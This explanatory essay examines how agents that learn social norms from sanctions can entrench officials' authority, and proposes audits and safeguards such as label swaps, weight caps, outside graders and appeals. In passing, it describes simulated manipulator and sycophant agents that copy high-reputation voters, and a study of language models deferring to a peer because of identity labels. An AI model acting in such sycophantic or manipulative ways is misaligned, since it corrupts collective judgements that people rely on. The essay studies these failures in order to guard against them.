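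People with low standing may also find it harder to improve their standing. *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans*, a review of research on status, describes a possible "reputational poverty trap", in which such people gain less status from what they do, whatever their abilities. A teenager who correctly scolds a litterer might get less credit than an adult would.

### If the authority decides what the norm is

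Someone who favours heavy role weights has a good reply to these worries, which all depend on the assumption that the warden can be wrong about the norm. In some communities, the norm may simply be whatever the recognised authority enforces. If so, grading the warden as correct every time is accurate, 0.96 is if anything too low, and the visitor who objects has misunderstood how the community works. Similarly, a newcomer to football would misunderstand the game if they gave the referee's whistle no more weight than one spectator's shout.

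The argument about common classification strengthens the reply, because people who need to coordinate their punishments have a reason to follow one source. Some norms are also plainly set by an authority. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* uses the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's distinction between rule norms, such as paying taxes, which an authority imposes on the basis of an agreement among members, and social norms, such as not littering, which rest on mutual belief. If the council sets the park's closing time at nine, visitors who think it should be ten have no competing evidence about when the park closes.

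The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed an extreme version of this reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He compared ordinary games with one he called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. In an ordinary game the scorer's ruling is final, but players can still say that it was wrong, because the scorer is trying to apply a scoring rule. If a park lets people appeal against fines, or if visitors say that a warden "got it wrong" and other visitors understand them, the wardens' decisions are not a case of scorer's discretion.

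The reply is largely right if the learner only wants to know what people enforce, because the warden can fine the newcomer whatever the visitors think.

But this justifies giving weight to the real enforcer, and the loop cannot identify who that is. The learner used its own beliefs to judge that the warden was right and did not check whether any penalty followed. Suppose the office has quietly stopped collecting this warden's fines and usually backs the visitor. A learner in the loop would still give the warden a weight of 0.96 after 90 disagreements. If it had recorded which acts led to a penalty, and these matched the visitor's judgements 70% of the time, it would have reached weights of 0.33 for the warden and 0.67 for the visitor. Enforcement provides definite results that belief-based grading lacks, so a learner concerned only with enforcement has little reason to grade by belief.

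Another difficulty arises when many members of the community are learners. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, each agent punished what it had learned that others punish. If such agents all started with a small bias towards one sanctioner, they might begin to enforce that sanctioner's preferences, which would then become the norm. Each agent's high weight for the sanctioner would be accurate, but only because the agents had acted on it, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the sanctioner had any authority at the start. The songs whose false popularity became real went through a similar process.

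The reply mostly fails for endorsed norms, because the power to fine people is not evidence that visitors support a norm. The exception is a community whose members endorse the authority itself. Visitors may think that someone has to decide where dogs can run, and accept the council's decision even though many would have chosen differently. A council ruling is then good evidence of what they will accept as binding.

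The learner still has to get evidence of that acceptance from the visitors, because the council would claim their support whether or not it had it. Visitors may also accept the council's authority over dogs but not over what they wear, and they may object to a warden who goes beyond its bylaws. Even if they accept the council's right to decide, the learner should record separately whether they like the rule, since a visitor can obey a dog ban, scold others for breaking it and vote against it at the next council election.

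## Detecting and limiting entrenchment

A warden may have earned a score of 0.96, or the feedback loop may have produced it. To find out which, a designer or auditor can change one part of the learner's history, rerun the learner and compare the norms it infers. Nobody seems to have run the four tests below on a norm learner, although researchers have run similar ones on other systems. The calculations in this section are untested worked examples that reuse figures from earlier ones.

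### Swapping the role labels

The auditor swaps the labels of the warden and a visitor, keeps every act, scolding and outside check the same, and restarts the learner from the first day. In the feedback loop, where the warden started at 0.6 and the visitor at 0.4, the visitor would now finish at 0.96. Nobody's conduct has changed, so the label must have produced the whole gap between them.

Some change after swapping role labels is reasonable while records are short. Suppose outside graders have upheld three of a person's fifteen sanctions. With a base rate of 10%, that person has a likelihood ratio of 7 if labelled a warden and 2.8 if labelled an unknown visitor. After 150 sanctions with the same share upheld, the ratios are 2.8 and 2.3. The auditor should therefore repeat the swap on longer histories. If the label matters less each time, the learner is replacing its initial role-based estimate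 with evidence. If the label matters as much or more, the role is probably entrenched.

The test is especially useful for agents built on language models, which have no explicit weights on sanctioners to inspect. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran a related test on models that answer questions, see a peer's answer and then answer again. When the two disagreed, they measured how often the model switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. Removing the labels that showed whose answer was whose reduced the gap between the two rates from 0.608 to 0.024 for one Qwen model on a general knowledge test. These labels distinguished the model from its peer, not officials from ordinary members. The study also hid the labels instead of swapping them, which shows how much they matter but not whom they favour.

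### Removing the sanctioner with the highest weight

The auditor can also delete the most trusted sanctioner from the history and see which norms disappear. The learner then has to relearn everything from the edited history. If the auditor removed the warden only from the final calculation, the visitor would still have a score of 0.04, because the learner had already counted every disagreement with the warden against the visitor.

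If many norms disappear, the learner was relying on one person. That reliance may be justified when only the warden enforces the bylaws, so the auditor should ask independent observers about the missing norms before calling it a fault.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026) reports a similar test on a panel of four AI judges that decides by the median. Dropping one judge changed 3.8% of outcomes. Replacing the only judge in a single-judge system changed 7.9%, but the paper notes that this is a larger change, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The result still shows that no single judge controlled the panel. Other systems are more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports in its title that a few people's choices can decide which models rank highest.

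Removing accounts one at a time can miss a group that acts together. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, audited ERC-8004, a public system in which AI agents register on blockchains and clients leave feedback about them. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, for coordinated behaviour that suggested fake accounts. When they removed those reviewers' feedback, no valid feedback remained for 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base. An auditor should therefore remove suspected groups as well as individuals.

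### Comparing sanctions by officials with sanctions against them

To check whether the learner shields officials, the auditor can invent incidents in which someone is scolded for the same act, and vary only who scolds whom. Suppose the learner starts with a 5% probability that cycling on the path is forbidden, and expects visitors to comply 60% of the time and the warden 98%.

| Incident | Probability of the norm afterwards |
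|---|---|
| The warden (ratio 98) scolds a visitor | 67% |
| A visitor (ratio 27) scolds another visitor | 36% |
| The same visitor scolds the warden | 3% |

The difference between 67% and 36% comes from the two sanctioners' ratios, and that between 36% and 3% comes from the learner's belief that wardens rarely break norms. The auditor can then check whether the 98% comes from outside observation of wardens or from complaints the learner dismissed.

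### Replaying a reform

The auditor can also simulate a change in the norms and count how many incidents the learner needs to detect it. Suppose the warden scolds one cyclist in four until the council lifts the ban, and then stops. Each cyclist the warden ignores multiplies the learner's odds that the ban is still in force by about 0.75. A learner that saw three scoldings before the change needs about 24 ignored cyclists to bring that probability below 50%, and one that saw ten needs about 100.

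In a harder version, the warden keeps enforcing the old rule after everyone else has dropped it. If the warden still scolds more than about one cyclist in twelve, the learner's odds that the norm holds never fall in the long run, because each scolding outweighs the silences before the next one. To pass, the learner has to notice that nobody else objects and lower the warden's weight.

The traffic simulator in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, could be used to test how quickly a newcomer notices that a fine has changed. Each norm in the simulator is a condition with a fine attached, such as driving at no more than 50 km/h or paying €100. While the cars circulate, the system learns how obedience affects traffic jams and average journey times, and changes the fines accordingly. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested how quickly the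 system itself found good fines. To test a newcomer instead, an experimenter could add a learner that observes the traffic and then reduce one fine to zero. However, a learner that records only whether a fine occurred would miss a partial cut, such as from €100 to €20.

### Six safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested both grading by an outside party and a mechanism similar to the weight cap, in separate simulations. Appeals and the fading of old records are part of a simulated system, but nobody has measured what either contributes. An experiment on elected officials measured cooperation, not learning. Rotation and limits based on jurisdiction have been argued for but not tested.

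Several of these results come from *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), which describes how AI agents could vote on what to add to a shared knowledge base, with votes weighted by reputation. The simulation used 100 programmed agents, including honest voters, manipulators and sycophants (agents that agree with whichever voter has the highest reputation). Precision is the share of accepted items that are actually good.

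#### A cap on one agent's weight

Each scolding multiplies the odds of a norm, so the cap has to limit one person's total effect on the odds of any one norm. In the next table, the norm starts with a probability of 5%, the warden (ratio 98) scolds five people for the same act, and the learner can then ask independent observers who are each right 80% of the time.

| Most the warden can multiply the odds by | Probability after five scoldings | If the rule is shared: agreeing observers needed to reach 95% | If the rule is private: disagreeing observers needed to fall below 50% |
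|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | over 99.9% | 0 | 15 |
| 100 | 84% | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 51% | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 21% | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the warden enforces twenty rules, of which eighteen are shared norms and two are private preferences. Without a cap, the learner soon accepts all twenty and is wrong about two. With a cap of 20, it needs at least 54 answers from observers to accept the eighteen shared norms, but one disagreeing answer about a private rule lowers the probability that it is a shared norm to 21%. If the learner finds only one willing observer a day, learning the eighteen norms will take nearly two months, compared with an afternoon if it had relied on the warden alone.

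The learner can set the cap from its estimate of the warden's motives. A cap of 20 has the same effect as assuming a 5% chance that the warden would enforce a private rule against the act. That chance may be higher for music than for litter, in which case a single cap will be too loose for music and too strict for litter.

Johnson's simulation showed a similar trade-off with a "farming cap" that limits the accumulation of reputation. Removing the cap raised precision from 82.6% to 83.8%, but it also made reputation more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) from 0.105 to 0.124. Precision was much lower when one agent with a high reputation made every decision, at 69.0% compared with 79.1% for an unweighted majority vote.

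People can evade a cap by using several accounts, as Johnson acknowledges. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for combining answers from debating agents, limits the total weight of a group of clones, so that three clones with equal weights count for at most 1.11 times as much as one. However, the method must first detect the clones, and wardens who share a private interest may not look like clones.

#### Fading of old records

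Johnson's protocol multiplies an agent's counts of good and bad results by e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of rounds since the agent was last active. The score stays the same but rests on less evidence, so new evidence changes it faster. If the warden and the visitor in the feedback loop were both inactive for 100 rounds before an outside panel took over, the visitor would overtake the warden after about 85 reviewed disagreements instead of 230.

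Fading makes the learner forget well-founded records too, and honest people who take a break lose the benefit of theirs. It also makes the loop slightly worse if the learner still grades by its own beliefs. If the learner reduces old results by 1% a round, the warden reaches 0.97 instead of 0.96 after 90 disagreements, because the learner has forgotten some of its initial doubt.

#### Weights limited to a jurisdiction

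Separate weights for each kind of act stop a warden's authority over litter from spreading to music, but each weight is then based on fewer sanctions. A new warden with fifteen sanctions, all upheld, has a ratio of about 104 if the learner pools them, but only about 50 for each kind of act if it divides them equally between five kinds.

The safeguard fails if officials set the limits of their own jurisdiction. A bylaw against "disturbing other visitors" could cover almost anything the warden dislikes, so the learner should get those limits from someone other than the warden and interpret vague ones narrowly.

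#### Graders outside the hierarchy

Outside grading breaks the feedback loop most directly, because the learner no longer decides who was right. In the simulations of Ye and Steinhardt, a small language model that was not competing with the agents checked their reports. This did at least as well as acting on every report in all twelve combinations of setting and adversary. The drawback is that checking grows with the number of reports. Adding reliability scores with escalating penalties reduced the checking in eight of the twelve combinations.

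The escalating penalties deter agents from mixing true reports with false ones to protect their scores, but they also magnify the effect of the grader's mistakes. A critic with twenty reports upheld and four wrongly rejected would have a simple score of 0.81. With escalating penalties and a penalty factor of 3, the score falls to 0.42, below a newcomer's starting score of 0.67. Ye and Steinhardt's agents held no offices, so the simulations do not show whether a grader would judge complaints about officials as fairly as other complaints.

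Outside graders also have to be independent of one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an audit framework for the human ratings used to train language models, warns that raters often work for the same vendor under similar conditions. If graders in the same group have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred graders in groups of twenty provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes separate agencies to calculate reputations, with an audit to confirm that the same record gets the same score in Singapore, London and Frankfurt. The audit would not detect a mistake that all the agencies share.

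Johnson's protocol rewards agents for agreeing with the weighted majority, but this vote is not an independent check, because the agents being judged are also the voters. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for this reward is circular, since it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the weight.

Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write and rate notes about misleading posts, introduced a similar rule in September 2022. Users now gain or lose the right to write notes partly according to whether their ratings match the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the system's main division of opinion fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Among 1,202 users active both before and after it, the correlation between their ratings and their ideological alignment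 with a note fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that minority raters were conforming to protect their standing. The lower correlation could also mean that people had started to judge notes on their merits, but that would not explain why controversial posts received relatively fewer notes. They propose weighting raters by how steady their judgements are, after allowing for each rater's usual leanings, so that a consistent dissenter keeps their influence. This weighting improved predictions of new ratings. A norm learner should still be wary of it, because a visitor who scolds every guitarist would also keep their influence, even if the community accepts guitar playing.

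Hiding graders' votes until everyone has voted is an easier precaution. In Johnson's simulation, removing this precaution lowered precision by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for removing the reputation weights. The simulation exaggerates the benefit if real agents copy one another's votes less than the programmed sycophants do. In a replay of real Community Notes ratings, hiding votes made almost no difference, probably because raters there cannot easily see one another's ratings anyway.

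#### Rotation and election

When the park replaces its wardens regularly, no individual can build up a protected record, and the learner sees which sanctions depend on the person and which on the office. But rotation loses experience, both the warden's and the learner's, when a proven warden with a ratio of 104 is replaced by a new one at 36. It also doesn't remove an interest that belongs to the office, such as a share of the fines.

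Elections let visitors remove a warden whose rules they reject. However, the experiment with Ugandan farmers did not test whether elected monitors judge violations more accurately. If the learner still gives elected wardens a higher starting weight, winning an election could become another way for a warden to entrench a private preference.

#### Appeals

An appeal should restore the critic's standing as well as cancel the penalty. In the earlier example, ten dismissed objections to the warden's cycling cut a visitor's ratio from 27 to about 6. If a panel later finds that the objections were right, deleting the ten recorded mistakes restores the ratio to 27, and counting the objections as correct raises it to 57. The learner should also recalculate any norms it inferred while discounting the visitor.

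Johnson's protocol includes several of these features. A new panel without the original reviewers hears each dispute, and a successful challenger gains reputation. However, only agents in the most trusted tier may file a dispute, so the critics who most need to appeal may be unable to. Reversing a decision also requires more reviewers and a larger majority than making it did, which discourages harassment but favours what the community has already accepted. The simulation never triggered the limits on how many disputes an agent may file, so it provides no evidence about them.

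### Separating protest from trolling

Some people object to a rule by breaking it openly. A learner that counts these acts as ordinary violations misses evidence that the rule lacks support. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose an architecture that records such protests. It distinguishes four kinds of intentional violation:

| Type | Example | What the agent wants | Response |
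|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | To avoid notice and punishment | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | A waiver | Record the violation and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post images that a platform bans, to get health content allowed | A change in the rule | Sanction, and a record for reform |
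| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter | To be seen and sanctioned | Sanction, and exclusion from the reform process |

The architecture has three stages. A monitor first establishes which norms applied and whether the agent broke one. A classifier then assigns the violation to a single type, and the institution responds based on that type. If information is missing, the institution tries to complete the record before classifying the case.

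A violation counts as civil disobedience if the agent announces it publicly, presents it as a protest, accepts the sanction and gives an explanation that the institution validates. It counts as trolling if the agent announces it publicly, offers no reason, appears to want the sanction and also gives some positive sign of trolling, such as boasting or repeated provocation. Apart from exceptions and unintentional violations with a valid excuse, all other violations are direct disobedience.

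The institution that enforces the norm also classifies violations, so its authority again affects what counts as protest. Suppose a visitor rides along the path with a sign against the cycling ban and offers to pay the fine. The park office can't properly call the visitor a troll, because trolls give no reason, but it can reject the explanation. An explanation must be relevant, consistent with the agent's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence, and the office may regard the warden's own report as reliable. If it rejects the explanation, it treats the ride as direct disobedience, keeps no record of the protest, and may use the case to improve its monitoring. The office could also decide that an angry speech contains no argument, then treat the visitor's earlier protests as repeated provocation.

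Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an infallible institution, and they leave the right to contest its decisions to future work. They did not test the architecture because they thought they would learn no more about its weaknesses from a toy system than from conceptual analysis. They also exclude whistleblowing, which people may do anonymously, so the architecture has no obvious place for a critic who is afraid to be identified.

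If the office never acts on protests, agents may also stop protesting openly. In an example from Slavkovik and colleagues, an agent weighs the reasons for and against each of three options: obeying the rule, breaking it quietly and protesting openly. With their figures, open protest comes out best, mainly because it may lead to reform. If the reasons based on reform are set to zero, the agent should prefer a quiet violation to an open protest (the reasons for protesting fall from 6 to 2, while those against it weigh 4). The office would then see only direct disobedience, and might conclude that nobody objects to the rule.

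An outside panel could check the sorting by reclassifying a random sample of cases, including those labelled as direct disobedience or trolling, without seeing the office's decision or the names of the people involved. If the panel moves 30% of the cases involving criticism of wardens into civil disobedience, but only 5% of the rest, the office is probably filtering out criticism of its own staff, and a learner should stop using the office's labels to decide whose objections count. When the panel classifies a case as civil disobedience, the learner can infer from the fine that the office enforces the rule and from the protest that at least one person rejects it.
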